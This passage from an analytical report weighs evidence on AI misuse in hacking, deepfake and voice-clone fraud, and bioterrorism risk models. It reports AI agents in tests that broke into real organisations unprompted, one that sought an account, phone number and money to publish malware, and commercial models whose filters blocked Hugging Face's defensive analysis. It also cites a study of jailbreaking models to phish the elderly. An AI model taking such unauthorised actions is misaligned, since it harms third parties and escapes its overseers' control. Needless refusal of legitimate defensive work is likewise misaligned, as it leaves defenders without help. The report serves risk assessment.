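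The cases at Anthropic and Google are weaker evidence of skill. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that human attackers have used for years. These techniques add little risk by the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. AI added risk because nobody had to direct the attack or even intend it.

None of this evidence gives a success rate. Six runs in 141,006 is a tiny fraction, but most of the other runs gave the model no occasion to attack a real company. The OpenAI agents also don't represent what an ordinary criminal could assemble, because there were hundreds of them and they used a great deal of computing power.

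The low damage is also weak evidence either way. The agents' goal was to get test answers, and they had no use for stolen data. A criminal with the same access could have sold the data or demanded a ransom. But the criminal would also have had to find a buyer or frighten the victim into paying, then launder the money, and the tests included none of these steps.

US Senator Mark Warner said in June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. KIRO 7 reports that an official confirmed that testing had taken place, but that the agency and Anthropic declined to comment. The claim's significance depends heavily on how much access the testers gave the model to begin with.

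### Why hacking may move faster than biology

In the Active Site trial, AI could only give advice, and novices had to carry it out by hand. A hacking agent does the work itself, without relying on a novice, and a wrong command often produces an error within seconds.

Another attempt also requires little more than computing time. If Kimi K3's one success in ten reflects its true rate, 22 independent attempts would give it a 90% chance of finishing the range at least once. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, but the attacker can move on to another network. The Anthropic model that scanned about 9,000 targets broke into one, a rate of roughly 0.01%. That rate would be hopeless for someone trying to make a virus, but a scan of a million targets would produce about 110 break-ins.

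One run cannot establish that rate, and the arithmetic applies only to attackers who do not care whom they hit, such as many ransomware gangs. It does not apply to someone trying to black out a particular city, because each failed attempt warns the same defenders. The case for optimism is therefore stronger for catastrophic attacks on well-protected infrastructure than for routine crime.

Hacking also involves practical obstacles. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious software, and spent much of its effort trying to get a phone number and the money to pay for one. It failed at both, then found another way within the same run. This was a small obstacle compared with growing a virus.

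### Deliberate attacks and losses

The break-ins were accidents, but attackers also appear to have used AI on purpose. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers reported finding a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw, and said they had "high confidence" that someone had used AI to develop it. The attackers had planned to use it on many victims at once, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented this, according to Gülen (2026). The case is better evidence that AI has given attackers real help with a difficult task than Anthropic's disputed 2025 account of a Chinese espionage campaign. It is not evidence of losses, because the attack may never have happened.

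Google also said that groups connected to China and North Korea had shown "significant interest" in using AI to find flaws, according to ChatAI's *Google Thwarts AI-Powered Hacking Operation Targeting Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. This establishes intent, which the evidence on biology rarely does, but it doesn't establish that the groups succeeded.

If AI is making deliberate attacks much more common, the increase should eventually show up in figures that security firms, insurers and governments already have reason to collect, though each of these figures can mislead.

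| Figure | Expected change if AI helps attackers | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack | Shorter | Someone may have published working attack code |
| Number of flaws that attackers exploit | Higher | Investigators may simply be detecting more of them |
| Ransomware payments | Higher, after a delay | Victims may become less willing to pay |
| Incident responders' case reports | More and faster intrusions | Responders see only the victims who call them |

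The time to first attack should change first, because it depends on technical work that AI already does well. Ransom payments are closer to harm but easier to misread. Suppose AI doubles the number of break-ins from 1,000 to 2,000 while the share of victims who pay falls from 40% to 20%. The number of payments stays at 400, so counting only payments would miss the added harm to victims who refused to pay but still had to repair their systems.

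Comparing different kinds of victim would be more informative. AISI found that the leading downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Mythos Preview first finished the range in April 2026, so if that gap holds, anyone should be able to download a comparable model by about November. If a lack of models without safeguards has been holding attackers back, break-ins should then rise fastest at small organisations with poor security, where AISI's results apply most directly. An equal rise at well-defended companies would suggest some other cause. No rise at either over the following year would support the optimists.

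### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, in a programme called Project Glasswing. If attackers later get a similar model, defenders will already have found many of the flaws it can find. This head start helps as long as defenders use it to fix the flaws.

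Defenders' head start is short, though. GPT-5.5 had also finished AISI's range by May, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The gap between downloadable and closed models has also narrowed, and was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for flaws to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which defenders can now count on for months rather than years.

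Repairs also have to be nearly complete. If a company's software has ten flaws that a model could find, and the company has a 90% chance of fixing each in time, the chance that none remains is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

As security professionals often say, an attacker needs to find only one flaw to get into a network, while the defender has to close them all. Once inside, however, the attacker has to avoid notice at every step, because the defender needs only one alarm that someone acts on.

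In several of the 2026 cases, no one noticed the intrusion. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had breached were unaware of it, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents on 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and that staff decided to let the test continue. Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of AI. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days.

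Models may still be worse at spotting attacks than at carrying them out. The security company Simbian tested 11 models on its own benchmark and gave them all a failing grade. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence that an attack had left, according to Security Today (2026). But a defender doesn't need all the evidence. If an attack leaves ten independent traces and the model has a 46% chance of spotting each, it will miss all ten only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, though, real traces are mixed in with thousands of harmless oddities, and if a model flags too many of those, its users will learn to ignore it.

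Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. Restricting downloadable models to hinder attackers would also take this option away from defenders. Approving known defenders in advance would reduce the problem, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that does this.

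Measured capability may not translate into real-world defence either. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government account of using AI to search public code from across government for flaws, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws. A model can report a flaw in minutes, but someone still has to confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else and get it installed everywhere. Hugging Face had staff who could respond around the clock and the hardware to run its own model, but most of the small, weakly defended organisations that AISI thinks Mythos Preview could attack have neither.

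## Deepfake and voice-clone fraud: where capability became harm

Fraud is the clearest case of AI misuse reaching real victims. A criminal who can talk an employee into sending money doesn't need to break into the company's network. Organised criminals use AI every day, and their victims lose large sums. But victims were losing large sums before AI, so it is much easier to show that criminals use it than to show how much it has added to the losses.

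### From a phone call to a fake meeting

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised his boss's slight accent and the melody of his voice, and he paid. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), several officials knew of no earlier crime in which criminals clearly used AI.

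The evidence that the caller used AI in that case is weak. It comes from the firm's insurer, whose fraud expert copied his own voice with a commercial program and found the result convincing. Investigators identified no suspects, so the caller may have been a good mimic. He later asked for a second payment but did not get it. The executive had become suspicious because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, not because of the voice.

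Hong Kong police found their first face-swapping case in 2023. According to the Hong Kong government, police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and an AI program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000 (about US$26,000).

The next case was a thousand times larger. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. He then joined a video conference in which every other participant was fake. He put aside his first suspicions and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or US$25.6 million, according to Fortune (2024).

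The criminals did not need technology advanced enough to hold a live conversation. Police told reporters that the criminals had made the fakes from public video and audio of the executives, had recorded everything in advance and had not interacted with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

By 2025 deepfakes were a standard tool in at least one branch of organised crime. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 34 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia described how they had used AI since mid-2024. At least three-quarters mentioned fake faces or voices, such as a face-swap during a brief video call to reassure a victim.

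### What AI does in a romance scam

Those insiders worked in romance-baiting, a scam in which someone befriends or courts a victim online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from guarded compounds, and many of the workers are trafficking victims. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders in all, so their account of who does what is unusually detailed.

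| Stage | Work involved | AI's part in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Sending mass messages and dropping people who have little money or seem wary | Varying the opening messages, in early trials |
| Building trust | Chatting for weeks or months under a false identity | Translating, polishing and drafting replies; swapping faces on video |
| Taking the money | Pressing the victim to invest more and more | Little, because managers think it too important to delegate |
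| Hiding the money | Moving it through long chains of transactions | Little, for the same reason |

All 34 insiders said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, but none described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers still cost less than AI billed by the message. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as AI prices fall and police raid more compounds.

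In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% took the money, hid it, managed the rest or ran the technology. Suppose that AI took over all the chatting. If the workers it displaced could do the senior jobs, a division of the same size could handle up to

1 / 0.13 ≈ 7.7

times as many victims. If nobody could replace the senior staff and they were already fully occupied, the division would handle no more victims than before, but at a lower cost. Its profits would rise and its victims' losses would not.

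The work at Arup was probably split between AI and people in much the same way. AI supplied the faces and voices, but people presumably chose an employee who could make large payments and arranged accounts to receive the money. In the 2019 case, the criminals moved the money from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere, which voice cloning could not do.

### Whether listeners can tell

Cloned voices are good enough to fool most people much of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 Americans with the commercial service ElevenLabs. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs with a real voice and its clone, 100% of pairs with two real clips of one person, and 11% of pairs with two people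 who sounded alike.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and had to say whether each voice was real. They recognised 61% of the clones, but they also called 33% of the real voices fake. A suspicion that is wrong so often is a poor warning. If one in a hundred urgent calls from a relative were a clone, and the listener thought the voice sounded artificial, the chance that it was a clone would be

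0.01 × 0.61 / (0.01 × 0.61 + 0.99 × 0.33) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%.

People might do better or worse than this on a real call. The clips averaged about five seconds, and Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were more accurate with longer ones. But the listeners also knew that some voices were fake, while a parent who hears a frightened child is not expecting a fake voice.

Later experiments give little reason to think that people have improved. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of 16 scam calls to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment used only two human and two AI voices, none of them a clone of a particular person, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound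 realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones did not sound more human than real people, unlike some AI-generated faces, which look more human than real ones. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not make the listeners better at detecting them.

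### Clicks, trust and money

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a link or giving up a password, are easier to test on people who do not expect them. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who had agreed to receive marketing emails, and randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of phishing email.

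| Kind of email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. AI looked up each person online and wrote to them individually, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. The experts still did as well, which is consistent with the small benefit of tailoring in the persuasion experiments. If tailoring helps little, AI's main advantage would be its low cost. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large, but this figure comes from their own cost model, not from any criminal's financial records.

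Older people clicked much less in a later trial. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 108 older volunteers were sent 268 AI-written emails, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. The trial included no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

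Gressel and colleagues tested a slower kind of deception. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human and an AI, believing both were human. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better.

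Victims also lose no money just by installing an app or clicking a link. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Payment checks work no matter how convincing the voice or email is. The FBI says one of its operations against cryptocurrency scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

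Software filters have a mixed record. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms, but they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Gressel and colleagues found that three widely used filters caught none of the romance-baiting conversations in their study, probably because each message looks like ordinary friendliness.

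### What the official counts record

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It lists 22,364 of them, with reported losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
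|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, much as they did at Arup. Arup's loss was about 85% of the AI-related total that the FBI recorded for this crime in 2025, so a single successful fake meeting could nearly double the figure. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, perhaps the best-known use of voice cloning, account for just over $5 million in losses. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so they do not seem to be unusually exposed to AI-related fraud.

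Other official figures mostly don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. The US Federal Trade Commission put losses to all investment scams at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Adding that figure to the FBI's total could count some losses twice, because the same victim may report to both agencies. British authorities and Europol, the European police agency, do not appear to publish a comparable count of AI-related losses. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

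A few large cases can greatly increase total fraud losses. Lo (2024) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the number of online scams in Hong Kong rose by less than 1% in the first five months of 2024 from a year earlier, while losses rose by 37%, from HK$1.61 billion to HK$2.2 billion. Arup's loss of HK$200 million was about a third of the increase.

Since then, the city's figures have not shown a general wave of voice or email fraud. Hong Kong Police's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* reports that telephone deception fell by 6.3% and phishing by 60%, apparently in 2025. The Hong Kong government said that by November 2024 police had found or received reports of 21 fake videos of officials and celebrities, and that nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of one. These figures cover only one city, and victims may not know that a video or voice was fake.

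### How much AI added

The 4.3% in the FBI's report could be far too low, because a victim who receives a fluent message has no way of knowing that a trafficked worker used a chatbot to translate it. Cryptocurrency investment fraud took $7.2 billion from Americans in 2025, eight times the total that the FBI links to AI. The FBI says that Southeast Asian syndicates commit most of this fraud. If they use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders say, AI played some part in most of those losses.

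The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of over $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not prove it, because it would also exist if most scammers did not use AI. Victims can also wrongly believe that AI was used. In the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, a majority of listeners judged five of the eight human recordings to be AI. And some complaints may concern bogus investments in AI rather than scams carried out with it.

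Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure what AI added, because many would have succeeded without it. The added loss is

total losses × share involving AI × part of that share that would not have happened otherwise.

Nobody has measured the last term, and the second is very uncertain. The table uses the FBI's total of $20.9 billion to show how the answer changes. Apart from the reported 4.3%, the percentages are illustrative assumptions.

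| Share of losses involving AI | Added loss if 10% of it is new | Added loss if 50% of it is new |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, as reported | $0.09 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 20% | $0.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $5.2 billion |

The highest estimate is almost 60 times the lowest. It would account for about half of the increase in reported losses since 2022, which is a lot to attribute to one cause. If AI only replaced workers' typing, it would add nothing to losses, whatever share of scams involved it, though criminals would keep more of the money.

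The trend in reported losses does not show whether AI has increased fraud. Losses rose 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, mostly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. From 2022 to 2025 they rose 27% a year. Optimists can fairly say that fraud was growing faster before criminals had chatbots, but the yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger after 2022 ($3.5 billion) than before ($3.1 billion), and growth might have slowed more without AI.

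Losses to investment fraud among people aged 60 and over rose from $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1.8 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. The last increase came after AI had become routine in the scam compounds, so it could be evidence that AI made the harm worse. But the FBI's figures also change for other reasons. Phishing complaints from the same age group rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, and a change in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI classifies it, seems likelier than an eightfold increase in a single year.

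Some police forces do not count crimes involving AI separately. Hong Kong police recorded 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but do not track how many involved AI. The Hong Kong government explained that AI is a tool, not a category of crime. This is reasonable for police work, since blackmail is the same offence whatever the tool, but it means researchers cannot use these figures to study how AI's role in blackmail has changed over time.

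### Why fraud came first

Several features of fraud make it easy for criminals to turn a new capability into money. The entries below are rough judgments, and most have exceptions.

| Feature | Fraud | Influence operations | Cyber-attack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Very low for a message, higher for weeks of chat | Very low for a post, higher for a conversation | Low against weak targets | High |
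| Tolerance of failure | High | High | High if any victim will do, low for one chosen target | Low |
| Physical steps | Few | Almost none | Few | Many |
| Existing criminal industry | Large | Some, mostly tied to states or campaigns | Large | Almost none |
| Feedback | Fast and clear, in money | Views are visible, changed minds are not | Usually fast | Slow and hard to interpret |
| Defences | Bank checks, call-backs, filters | Account removal, people's lack of attention | Software repairs, monitoring | DNA screening, policing, vaccines |

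Influence operations also have low costs and can tolerate failure, yet their visible effects have been small, so those two traits don't fully explain the harm from fraud. Fraud differs from influence operations in its feedback and in the large industry behind it. The syndicates already had scripts, staff, fake investment sites and ways to launder money, so AI only had to fit into one part of a working business. Deceiving one investor may also bring in $100,000, far more than an influence operation gains by changing one vote.

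Cyber-attack has nearly all the same advantages, at least for criminals who don't care whom they hit, while biological attack has none. If these features are what matter, deliberate AI-assisted hacking should be the next kind of harm to grow. But four domains are too few to test six features separately. For example, an optimist who thinks physical steps are decisive and one who thinks an existing industry is decisive would both expect biology to come last.

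Fraud counts against the optimistic argument that criminals are too slow or too wary to take up AI. Within about two years of ChatGPT's release, every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI was using it. The compounds had rules for which models to use, and managers handed out successful prompts. Organisations had adopted AI much faster than the theory of slow diffusion would predict. However, most workers used AI as office staff do, to write and translate, and kept their old way of working.

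Deepfake and voice-clone fraud is much weaker evidence that high AI scores in biology will lead to mass harm. Pessimists and optimists would both have predicted that AI misuse would appear first where attempts are easy and people can repeat them thousands of times, so this fraud gives little reason to prefer either view. Deliberate attacks on well-defended networks would be a harder test of both views, because attackers who fail there face consequences.

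## Joining the steps: risk models and conditional forecasts

Researchers can study fraud by counting its victims, but for a biological attack that has not happened, they have to estimate the risk from evidence about the separate steps. Some build explicit models, while others ask experts how much a particular test result would change their estimate of the danger. Both methods turn a test score into an estimate of yearly risk, but they rely heavily on inputs that no test has measured.

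### How a risk model works

An analyst starts with one scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a method and a target. The analyst lists the steps and gives each one two probabilities, one without AI and one with it. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives the chance that a whole attempt succeeds. The expected harm is then

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

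The difference between the totals with and without AI is the marginal risk. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a workable plan | 30% | 60% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 5% | 10% |
| Avoiding discovery | 50% | 50% |
| Causing a large outbreak | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 0.15% | 0.6% |

Suppose a laboratory trial will soon show whether AI doubles the success rate at the second step or makes no difference, but nobody knows whether one person tries such an attack every ten years or ten people try every year.

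| Attempts per year | Successes per 1,000 years, no AI | With AI, if it does not help in the laboratory | With AI, if it doubles laboratory success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

The trial's result determines which of the last two columns to use, and their values differ by a factor of two. Varying the number of attempts changes the values in every column by a factor of 100.

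Analysts often handle this kind of uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks each input at random from its plausible range, multiplies the inputs, and repeats this thousands of times. The analysts then report the range that covers the middle 90% of the results. Suppose the estimated number of attempts could be off by a factor of 10 either way, and the estimate of AI's effect in the laboratory by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the final estimate could be off by a factor of about 10.4 either way. A perfect trial that removed all uncertainty about AI's effect in the laboratory would reduce that factor only to 10.

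A trial can still matter a great deal if it finds that AI does not help. If AI makes no step easier and attracts no new attackers, it adds no risk, however many people attempt an attack.

### Scoring a model's instructions

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, tried to automate this kind of estimate. They asked a small downloadable model with weakened safeguards how to make weapons and split its answers into steps. Software then estimated each step's chance of success, largely from results on similar benchmark questions. Multiplying these chances gave a 0.82% chance of success for sarin and 1.18% for anthrax.

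They multiplied each chance by the average number of people killed or injured in past attacks. For sarin, the average was 2,315, so the score was about 19 casualties per attempt, compared with 0.6 for anthrax. The difference comes entirely from the history of attacks, since the model's instructions scored slightly better for anthrax. The sarin average covers five events that killed at least 1,875 people in total. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, so nearly all of those deaths came from other attacks, and a lone novice probably could not match some of them.

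To get a yearly figure, Kim and Potluri multiplied their estimate of casualties per attempt by 30, the number of mass murders they count for the United States in 2017. The result, 568 sarin casualties a year, holds only if 30 people a year attempt a sarin attack with the model's help. Here too, the least certain input, the number of attempts, has a very large effect on the answer.

Two raters with doctorates judged the same instructions. They gave the anthrax instructions a 16.5% chance of success, 14 times the software's estimate, but were close to the software on sarin. Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but the anthrax result suggests that the error may be larger than that. They also say that an error of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1%. That holds if the errors roughly cancel, but if the software overestimates each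 of ten steps by 10%, the final score is 2.6 times too high.

MOCET also assumes that a correct instruction is enough to complete a step, which optimists dispute. It assumes too that the attacker cannot check facts or ask follow-up questions, which tends to lower its estimate of the risk. It has no figure for what the same person could do without AI, so it does not measure uplift.

### A common scale for companies' thresholds

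*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale for comparing AI companies' safety rules. OpenAI's cyber threshold, for example, describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm it could add. The paper translates both into expected yearly harm and adjusts for how a company releases a model, because a model that anyone can download reaches more attackers than one restricted to approved customers.

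For cyber-attacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion, nearly three-quarters of it from phishing and other common crimes. They assume that AI gives defenders no benefit, although they think defensive AI is most mature against common crimes. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from those crimes, the total added harm would fall to $31 billion.

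Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. An increase of $68 billion would also be hard to confirm, because it is much smaller than the uncertainty in the $500 billion. Their proposed minimum standard for cyber risk therefore requires stronger safeguards once a model's rate of finishing AISI's mock company network is distinguishable from zero, regardless of the dollar figures. They use a confidence interval so that one lucky run won't decide the matter, but under their formula a single success always triggers the requirement.

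They could not set a comparable standard for biology. Their review found that AI's uplift is large for information, where some tests are saturated, and substantial for work related to designing an agent. For the full sequence of steps, they found it low and uncertain. This last finding relies mainly on Anthropic's trials, in which biologists using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. These small trials compared written protocols, so they do not show whether anyone could carry out the full sequence.

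Multiplying one small probability per stage can also make an attack look harder than it is, because some stages offer a choice of routes. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues think that acquiring materials and spreading an agent may be such stages. They also warn that laboratory automation may weaken the physical barriers, so a low estimate for the full sequence could go out of date. A larger difficulty is that there have been too few biological attacks to check the biological estimates against, whereas incident reports can correct a poor estimate of how often hackers succeed.

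### One scenario in more detail

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models a single threat, in which one person, or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, estimates how many people have relevant training, how many could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try, how often an epidemic would follow and how many people it would kill.

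He then asks what would change if two test results came in. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory. In the other, judges rate attack plans written with AI as satisfactory. His estimates assume nobody adds new safeguards.

| Estimate | Before | After both test results |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
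| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that a trained biologist is more likely to attempt an attack than a graduate in another subject. Neither test measures everything behind the sevenfold increase, which also depends on his assumptions that AI doubles the success rate of biologists with doctorates and makes people without a biology doctorate twice as likely to try. With his central figures, the risk would rise only about fourfold if AI made people more capable but no more willing.

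Evidence on willingness is very poor. Righetti's high estimate of how many biologists would try in a given year is 100 times his low one. Public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend one. Police records that researchers cannot see might narrow the range of his estimate more than another laboratory trial would.

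Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the model. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's. This gives only limited support for his estimate, because they had read a draft of his reasoning and may have started from his numbers. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the expected deaths.

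### Forecasts that depend on a test result

In a conditional forecast, forecasters skip the intermediate steps and estimate how likely an event is, then how likely it would be given a certain test result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of this kind, in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

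| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last row, AI companies protect their models against attempts to get past safeguards, and the law requires DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk. The study's safeguards also included keeping the leading models closed, but downloadable models that outscore expert virologists already exist, so the experts' estimate may not apply today.

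The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. It would be far more alarming if half of non-experts could make influenza virus than if an AI scored highly on a written test, yet the median estimate was slightly lower for the influenza result. Medians from 46 people are imprecise, so the small difference may be noise. But the experts do not seem to have distinguished much between a capability test and proof that people could do the work.

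OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, though most participants had not expected AI to do so until after 2030. To be consistent with their earlier answers, the experts should then have raised their estimates to about 1.5%.

A later survey gives little sign of such an increase. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that, months after o3's result, a group of 77 people put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. Their question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The groups were different, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3. The survey is still a reason to doubt that experts change their estimates as much after a result as they predict beforehand.

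One explanation is that a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of the condition. The 2025 study asked people to imagine that AI passed the test by early 2026, which most thought unlikely. They may have assumed that AI would then be advancing quickly in every other respect too, and raised their estimates partly for that reason. If so, only part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would be due to what the virology test measures, and the rest would be due to people imagining a generally more dangerous world.

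### Predictions of the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial of novices offered a rare chance to check forecasts against a result. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
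|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated both groups the most, but there were so few of them that the difference from the others could be chance. Risk models often rely on experts to estimate how many untrained people could do laboratory work, so if specialists overestimate novices by a factor of four or more, these models may exaggerate the danger both with and without AI.

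Forecasters in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, while those in the second overestimated how much AI would help people in the laboratory.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change compared with the original disagreement. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so they may have moved closer together without becoming more accurate.

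Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 came out differently. If 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, the median estimate was 0.3%. At 25%, with only 5% succeeding without AI, it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the estimated risk. It would not rise further partly because the question also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with novices. Extrapolating to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%.

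Few of them expected such a large gain soon. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A new trial could show whether those predictions are too low, as the forecasts of virology scores were.

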